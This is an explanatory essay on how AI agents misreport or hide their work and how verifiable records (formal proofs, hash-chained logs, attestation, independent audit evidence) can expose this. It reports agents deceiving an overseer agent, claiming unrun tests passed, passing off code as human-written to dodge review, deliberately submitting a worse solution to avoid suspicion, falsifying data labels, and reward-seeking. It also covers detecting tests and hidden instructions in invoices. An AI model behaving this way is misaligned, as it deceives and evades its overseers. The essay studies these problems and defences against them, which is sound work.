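Human receivers in the disclosure experiments were not skeptical enough of senders who stayed silent. Mahmud and colleagues measured similar skepticism with a "pessimism" score, which is the amount by which a receiver's estimates of omitted facts fall below the average values of those facts. A receiver that treats an omission as uninformative scores zero.

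The five receivers scored between 0.03 and 0.10 in the small games, and Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00 in the large ones. All of these scores are near zero, but the score can't get very high when the sender omits little. As a rough guide, suppose facts run from 0 to 1 and average one half. Senders in the small games omitted about 28% of what mattered, so a receiver that assumed the worst about every gap would have scored only about 0.14. By comparison, a receiver that scored 0.10 was fairly skeptical. Senders in the large games omitted about 59%, so a receiver that assumed the worst would have scored about 0.30. The three models scored far below that because they filled the gaps with something close to the average.

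That would be naive in the 1-to-5 game, where disclosure is free. In MixTalk the sender pays for every claim, so it may leave out a decent fact to save money. Under the earlier formula for costly disclosure, if stating a fact costs a fifth of the range, senders with anything below 0.4 stay silent, and the receiver should value silence at 0.2. The receiver should therefore value silence above zero but below one half, unless claims cost so much that nobody would pay to state even a perfect score.

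The game also gives receivers other reasons not to read much into an omission. Half of the facts cannot be checked, and omitting one of these tells the receiver little because a claim about it would have proved nothing. For some facts, the sender wants an accurate estimate and has no reason to hide a low value. The instructions also told receivers to assume the usual value of an omitted fact if they had no relevant information. A model that does so may be following those instructions, whereas nobody told the students at Harvard how to interpret an omission.

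GPT-5-mini's behavior across the three games is harder to justify. It was least pessimistic about omitted facts when stated facts were always true, and became more pessimistic as claims became less reliable. In theory, its pessimism should have decreased as claims became less reliable, because an omission is the worst sign when the sender could have proved something better. The model seems to have judged omissions by how trustworthy the sender was in general, though free claims in the second game also gave it a reason to be pessimistic about them.

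### False claims to an overseer

The MixTalk receiver knows what the sender wants, but an AI agent that reviews another's work may have only the proposal and some reference documents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied such reviews in data protection, software code and research methods. One AI agent asked a second, the overseer, to approve a request that the overseer had grounds to reject.

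When the first AI agent was told to persuade the overseer without making anything up, it made at least one false claim in 57% of runs, compared with 3.5% when nobody had asked it to influence the decision. Honest error could explain some of the increase, since the persuasion runs could go on longer and so left more room for mistakes, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Among these persuasion runs, those with false claims produced 62% of the approvals, so they won approval about 1.2 times as often as those without.

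In other runs, the instructions asked for deception. Overseers approved 43% of the runs that contained a false claim and 27% of those that didn't. The rates were 48% and 16% in the data protection reviews, but 48% and 44% in the code reviews. These differences are correlations, since nobody assigned false claims at random. The models that made more false claims may also have been more convincing in other ways.

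Smith and colleagues assigned the instructions themselves. Telling the first AI agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, and telling it to persuade raised them by 19. Part of each increase may come from extra chances to win approval, because these runs continued after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision. The count of false claims includes only statements that the reference documents contradict, so it leaves out invented facts that the documents don't mention.

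### Reports of work that never happened

In these experiments, the instructions gave the models an incentive to mislead someone. AI agents in ordinary use have also reported work they hadn't done. The best sources on this are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the clearest case. While working on an internal research draft, the model GPT-5.6 Sol changed the text to say that an equation had been computed and verified, "even though it knew it had not." When someone challenged this, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it from the integral. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged the case. This case counts as invention rather than a mistake because the monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

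Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, lists similar failures from the company's own use of the model:

- It said it had tested its work end to end "when it had not."
- It concluded that it had found a security issue, on the basis of a test that it hadn't run.
- It reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough.
- It tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

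The first two cases are false statements about what the model had done. A complete log would refute them, but it wouldn't show whether the model had lied or lost track of its own work. The third looks like carelessness, because the release may well have been healthy. In the fourth, the model had a motive. The cases come from 886 internal sessions, according to the *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card that also lists guesses presented as facts among six recurring problems.

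Developers report that newer models hide or make up evidence less often. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor in simulated ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen because they were likely to lead a model to report actions or checks that never took place. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often as the newer Astra. In another test, Sol failed to mention that its search tool was broken ten times as often as Astra did. Digital Applied (2026), a technology agency's review of Anthropic's June system card, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

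Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports more mixed results. This model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task, but it is less honest under pressure. It also more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low, so an agent that refuses to lie on its own account may still lie for the person who deploys it.

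The lower rates are less trustworthy if the models know they are being watched. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it had a reason to falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. But in some follow-up conversations, it repeated its earlier false claims to a human or withheld corrections.

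This is about a 200-fold improvement. But across Apollo's tests at the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested in half of the samples, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence either way.

It is also becoming harder to tell fabrication from error. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. A monitor that sees only actions often can't distinguish a deliberate failure from an honest one. The sentence about what GPT-5.6 Sol "knew" depended on reasoning that a later model might not write down. Records that the AI agent can't edit would at least show what it did.

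### Why training may favor a pleasing report

Reinforcement learning is one likely reason that models invent test results, which none of the companies intended. In this kind of training, a grader, often another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. In the terms used so far, the model is the sender and the grader is a receiver.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and the grader gives one point for a reported success and nothing for a reported failure. The grader checks one report in ten and gives nothing if it finds the report false. A model that reports truthfully averages 0.6 points. One that always reports success averages 0.96, because nine-tenths of its false reports go unchecked. If the grader checked nine reports in ten, always reporting success would still average 0.64. Like the job applicant with one good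 reference who claims two, the model has nothing to lose by lying, because if the grader catches a false report, the model gets the same zero it would have got for admitting failure.

A model trained in this way might learn only a habit of reporting success. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn something more general, which they call reward-seeking: working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do the job properly. The two behave differently when the grader is flawed, because the reward-seeker then favors what looks correct over what is correct.

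The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. If the documents had covered only what the grader rewards, a model might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, and followed the grader to be helpful.

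Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues ran this on an early and a late saved version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
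| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both directions, each time against the supposed wishes of the company's leadership. Its belief about the grader shifted its choices by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. Later versions also sided with the grader more than earlier ones did on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted even more, moving an average of 86 points towards what it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

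The promise experiment covers only one kind of task, and the documents themselves may have drawn the models' attention to honesty. The public never used these versions of o3. Released models go through safety training, which should discourage false reports.

Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because safety training also uses graders. A reward-seeker could learn that graders reward honesty in certain situations and still be seeking the grader's approval. They cite a case from one of Anthropic's system cards in which a Claude Mythos model had accessed the correct answers without permission. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A grader that looked only at the solution would have seen ordinary, slightly flawed work.

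## What makes a record hard when AI agents write the records?

A log of the files the Claude Mythos model had opened would have exposed it, but only if the model couldn't edit the log and the reader knew the log was complete. The same two questions apply to any record of an AI agent's work, namely whether an agent that did not do the work could have produced the record, and whether the reader would know if a record were missing.

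A written report does badly on both. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, points out that AI output can look competent without being accurate, which leaves the checking to the person who delegated the work. Hila recommends "verifiable disclosure", meaning output that is easy to check independently. Users can get it by asking for evidence, by having other AI agents try to refute the answer, or by keeping a trace of where each claim came from. But an agent can invent a citation or a trace as easily as a conclusion, so these methods depend on something the agent can't write itself.

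### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, the result is its own evidence. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that determines how the prime numbers are spaced. It is a formal proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

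Nobody has to trust Alpöge or the AI to accept the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, although no one could have read its 17 million lines in that time. Any file that a sound checker accepts is a proof, whoever wrote it. An AI agent that hasn't found a proof can pass only by copying someone else's or by cheating the checker, and the volunteers who checked this proof closed off the known ways to cheat.

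Lean lets an author declare new axioms, so a dishonest author could fake a proof by declaring the theorem itself as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Malicious code in the file could also interfere with the checking, so the volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy that contains only data.

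The checker itself may have a bug. People found several such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked to. As a precaution, the volunteers used several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers, including Breitner's own con-leche, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Con-leche checked the proof in less than four minutes on a large machine, and Sutherland posted the files and commands so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

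No proof checker can verify that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all the numbers to be zero, which makes it false. That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A worse mistake would be to restrict the statement to numbers that meet some impossible condition, because the proof would then be trivial and every checker would accept it.

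The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to confirm. It takes up a few lines in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it before the proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's file proves exactly that statement. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work turned up 34 noteworthy points where the published proof needed a repair or a different route, so it has already improved on that proof.

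But the list includes 26 exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. To know what Axiom proved, someone has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and by mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, because a slip in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. The proof is weaker evidence against a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

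A genuine proof of a different theorem can also mislead a reader. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, covering 372 open problems. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" may still think the code proves the main theorem when it proves a lesser one.

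Failed attempts also stay hidden, though this matters less than it did with drug trials, because a proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first. But the failures matter for judging how capable the model is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 372 of the 4,000 problems it was given, or about 9%. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the attempts. Readers can confirm the 372 by checking the proofs, but they have to trust OpenAI's figure of 4,000.

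### Logs that expose later changes

When an AI agent's work ends in an email or a payment, as most office work does, the evidence of what the agent did is usually a log. The harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools, normally writes this log as it runs.

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short code, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with short invented codes:

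| Entry | What goes into the hash | Resulting hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Tests started" | A fixed starting value, the number 1 and the text | 7c1e |
| 2. "Three tests failed" | 7c1e, the number 2 and the text | b40a |
| 3. "Report sent" | b40a, the number 3 and the text | e953 |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "All tests passed". Its hash becomes 51d8, which no longer matches the b40a that went into entry 3. A careful forger will also recompute entry 3's hash, which becomes 0f27, and the chain is consistent again. Only a reader who kept a copy of entry 3's original hash, e953, can see that something has changed.

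So the log is only as reliable as the outside storage that holds its latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, lets operators keep that hash where nobody can overwrite it, and acknowledges that a privileged user could otherwise rewrite the whole log table unnoticed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when a company runs its own log, readers still have to trust the company.

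A chain is a slow way to check one entry. To connect the first of a million entries to the latest hash, the reader has to recompute the whole chain. A hash tree avoids this. With four entries, the log's keeper hashes each entry, hashes the four results in pairs, and then hashes those two results together to get a single hash called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends the hash of entry 4 and the hash of the first pair. The reader hashes entry 3, hashes the result together with the hash of entry 4, hashes that together with the hash of the first pair, and checks that the final result matches the root.

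Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give about a million entries, so proving that an entry is in a log of that size takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), linking hashes goes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on dating documents, and Crosby and Wallach later showed how to build trees that give these short proofs. Their trees also make it possible to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses hash trees across the whole internet.

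None of this makes an entry true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it could only show that nobody had changed the records since the harness wrote them.

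Numbering the entries makes it harder to hide one. If a reader receives entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 must exist, and whoever holds it can't claim that there was nothing to show. That removes the doubt behind the Dye cutoff, so the reader can again treat silence as bad news. A missing entry at the end leaves no gap, though, so the reader also needs to know how many entries there should be. An event that never got a number also leaves no gap. Logging the start of each test before anyone knows the result helps here, because if the AI agent then leaves out a failed result, the record still shows a test that started and never finished.

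Logs can also lose events when nobody is trying to hide anything. Dai, Yang and colleagues describe a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs of all 19 looked complete.

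### Signatures and hardware attestation

To create a digital signature, the signer of a document uses a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that private key and that the document hasn't changed since. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the document, but not that the contents are true or that the key's owner knew about them.

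If an AI agent can have the signing program sign anything, its signature on a test report doesn't make the report harder for the agent to fake. In the design of *aiAuthZ*, the software that runs the agent holds no keys, and a separate machine decides what the agent may do and records the decision. To forge an approval, the agent would have to break into that machine.

*NovaFabric* also has a time-stamping service sign the hash of each session. The signature shows that the session record existed by a certain time, so nobody can write the record later and backdate it. But an AI agent can still hide records. It could get time stamps for two forecasts, one that prices will rise and one that they will fall, and later show only the one that came true.

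Hardware attestation uses a signature to show which program a computer is running. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it. The reader then sends the computer a random number, so that the computer can't replay an old answer. The processor signs the hash and the random number together with a key. This key depends on secrets built into the chip, and the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read it. The reader checks the chip maker's certificate for the key and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

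If the program is a logger whose code the reader has examined, the operator can't secretly replace it with one that leaves out failures. The reader relies on the chip maker instead of the operator. But even an attested logger records whatever reaches it, including an AI agent's false report that a delivery arrived.

Someone with physical access to the computer may be able to steal the key. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts attestation keys from recent Intel processors with a cheap device attached to the computer's memory. Someone with such a key can forge attestations. The computer's owner usually has the best access to it, and may be the party the reader doubts.

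### Records that someone else writes

Auditors have dealt with this problem for much longer than computer scientists have. The international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, has long included rules of thumb about reliability. Evidence from independent sources outside the company is better than evidence from inside it, and internal records are more reliable if the company has good controls over them. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is better than evidence they get indirectly, and originals are better than copies. The standard allows exceptions to all of these rules.

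Bank confirmations follow from these rules. The auditor asks the bank how much money the company has there, and the bank replies to the auditor. Under a companion standard, ISA 505, auditors have to keep control of the request and the reply, because a company that handles the letters could alter or replace them. In 2003 the auditors of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had a letter confirming that a subsidiary held €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The letter was a forgery, and the account didn't exist. Even a genuine confirmation covers only one bank, so it can't reveal an account the company has somewhere else.

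Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows two more terms from auditing. "Occurrence" means that the recorded events happened, which is not true of a forged entry. "Completeness" means that the record contains every event, so hiding an event violates it. To test occurrence, an auditor starts with the company's books and looks for outside evidence of each entry. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the outside evidence and looks for it in the books. Often there is no outside evidence to compare with an AI agent's log, and then an auditor can't run either test.

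Zhao proves that a log an AI agent writes itself can never establish that the agent broke no rules. Suppose the log shows 200 payments, each with a manager's approval. It would look the same if the agent had made another payment without approval and left it out. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they would verify in both cases. Proving that every payment had approval therefore requires an independent record in which the extra payment would appear. Disproving it is easier, because it takes only one payment in the bank's records that has no approval in a complete list of approvals.

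The proof assumes that independent record keepers are accurate and that the AI agent can't alter their records. Dai, Yang and colleagues tested a similar setup. They kept a second log outside the harness, recording where the harness calls the model and where it acts on the computer, two steps it can't avoid. They then checked each log against the other. With rules fixed before the runs began, this method caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

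Careful reading was a poor substitute. The researchers gave one log at a time to three language models and a panel of people, and asked whether anyone had altered it. The results on 115 altered records and 115 originals were:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

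The models correctly worked out from the log what had gone wrong in a run 74% to 91% of the time, but they couldn't tell whether the log was accurate. The researchers had rejected alterations that were easy to spot, so clumsy forgeries would be easier to catch. Still, none of the 16 harnesses and similar frameworks they examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

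### A purchasing department run by AI agents

In a hypothetical company, four AI agents handle the purchasing. One places orders, another files delivery notes, a third pays invoices, and a fourth writes the monthly performance report. All four can write to the same database. The suppliers, the bank and the warehouse are outside that database, and the warehouse staff run a gate scanner that logs every delivery.

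| Record | Who could forge it | Who could omit it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Any of the four AI agents | Any of the four AI agents | The supplier's own order list |
| Delivery note | The supplier, or an AI agent that edits the filed copy | The supplier, or the AI agent that files it | The gate scanner and a stock count |
| Invoice | The supplier, or an AI agent that invents a supplier | The AI agent that receives it | The bank's payment list and the supplier's statement of account |
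| Performance report | Any of the four AI agents | Any of the four AI agents | All of the above |

Many companies pay an invoice only if it agrees with the order and the delivery note. This is a good safeguard when a buyer, a warehouse worker and a supplier each write one of the three. It is much weaker in this department, because an AI agent reporting a purchase that never happened can create all three documents in the database and make them agree.

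The outside records are harder to get around. Suppose the March report lists 200 orders from the department, all marked as delivered. The gate scanner recorded 210 deliveries, and 198 of them match an order in the report. The two orders with no matching delivery may never have arrived, or the AI agent may have made them up. The 12 deliveries with no matching order may mean that something is missing from the report, such as purchases that cost too much. Neither figure proves dishonesty, because the two orders might have come by post and some of the 12 deliveries might belong to another department. But somebody now knows which 14 cases to check.

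The same comparison is less informative if the scanner was broken for a day. An order due that day would have no scan whether or not it arrived. Zhao calls such a case "undecidable" and would have the auditor report which record is missing rather than a violation. This is fairer than skepticism when the record could be missing by accident, but it gives a dishonest operator a reason to lose records. Zhao therefore treats a lost log as a failing in its own right.

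The supplier's delivery note and invoice count as one piece of evidence, because the supplier writes both. If the supplier delivers 80 filters and charges for 100, only the warehouse can contradict it. The bank can confirm that the money left the account and where it went, but not how many filters arrived.

The documents that AI agents decide not to file are the hardest to check. Suppose that, according to the report, the department always took the cheapest quote, and the file for one order holds three quotes. If the ordering AI agent asked five suppliers, two quotes are missing, and nothing in the file shows it. The company can find out only if all email passes through a gateway that keeps its own log of the five requests and the replies.

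Approvals need similar care. Zhao describes an AI agent that emails a document to a journalist after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. Company policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment in advance on a separate server, which has no record of such an approval. The click leaves only the AI agent's own record that somebody agreed to something. In the purchasing department, the server's record of an approval should include the supplier, the amount and the bank account. Otherwise, an AI agent could use an approval for one payment to make another. Even then, the record can't show whether the person understood what they were approving. Zhao made up the email case as a teaching example and hasn't tested the method on a real company.

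### Four AI agents, one witness

When one AI agent places orders and another records deliveries, the delivery agent's confirmation of what the ordering agent wrote is independent evidence only if the ordering agent can't edit what the delivery agent reads. Otherwise, the delivery agent may just be repeating the ordering agent's claims. The confirmation is also weak evidence if both agents benefit when the report looks good, because cross-checking reports only works when someone is penalized for a false match.

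AI agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra approval may add little evidence, as with certificates from one issuer. If three agents each miss 10% of false invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about 1 in 1,000. But if 8% of false invoices contain something that fools the shared model, such as a hidden instruction to approve the payment, all three will miss at least 80 in 1,000.

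Using models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than hoped. When Dai, Yang and colleagues asked three model readers which of their evidence had support beyond the AI agent's own words, all three overestimated the share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Changing the vendor didn't remove this weakness, although the models may have been wrong about different items. A gate scanner is far less sophisticated than any of these models but provides better evidence, because hidden text in an invoice can't affect it.

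### Audit trails and the law

Several groups are now building audit trails for AI agents. *NovaFabric* packages a whole session with its signatures and time stamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) chains the entries and posts their fingerprints to a blockchain, so outsiders can check the record without trusting the operator. It explicitly does not aim for completeness. The recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that all of them do. A buyer of "tamper-proof logs" should therefore ask, as Zhao suggests, which record the AI agent does not write.

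Zhao describes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records for AI agents, but its minimum list of fields includes only the action requested, not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an AI agent sent an email, but not who it was sent to.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, after an amendment in July 2026, the requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list, so the department described above would probably be exempt.

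Zhao's main objection to Article 12 is that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. A company could comply with a log that its own AI agent writes. Article 12 still makes it harder to claim that no log ever existed, as does the duty to preserve records for a lawsuit.

### What it costs, and who gets recorded

Independent records cost money. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes. A gateway that every payment passes through needs staff to run it, and when it breaks down, payments stop. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to add less than a thousandth of a second per event, so recording may be cheap, but investigating 14 odd deliveries every month is expensive.

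Checking mostly takes up the checker's own time, but it benefits everyone who later relies on the work. Hila argues that this makes careless delegation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user saves time by skipping checks but all of them end up with less reliable information. The argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it gives companies a reason to require outside records instead of leaving the choice to each employee.

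People who click "approve" a hundred times a day stop reading what they approve, so requiring a person to approve every action isn't a good way to cut down on records. Zhao prefers letting someone approve a batch of actions in advance, within limits that the server can check, such as "these six documents to this lawyer".

The privacy objection is more serious, because a complete log of an AI agent's work is also a log of the people it deals with. In the purchasing case it would include suppliers' emails, drivers' names and the hours when warehouse staff scanned deliveries. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by storing the encrypted contents separately from the hashes. The operator can erase the contents and keep the hashes, so the chain still verifies, and the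 log records the erasure as a new entry. A reader can still see that the original entry existed and that someone erased it, but not what it contained.

With this solution, an operator could still use a privacy rule as an excuse to erase something embarrassing, so the log should also record who ordered the erasure and on what grounds. A hash can also reveal short or predictable contents. Someone who knows that an erased entry held a salary can hash every plausible salary until one matches, unless the system added a secret random number to the original before hashing it.

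Companies can avoid part of the problem by recording less. The outside record only needs the fields that settle the claim. For payments, the supplier, amount, account and time are usually enough. The gateway can store a hash of an attachment instead of the attachment itself, and an AI agent's drafts and internal notes don't have to pass through the gateway. Zhao recommends limits on who can read the outside record and how long the company keeps it.
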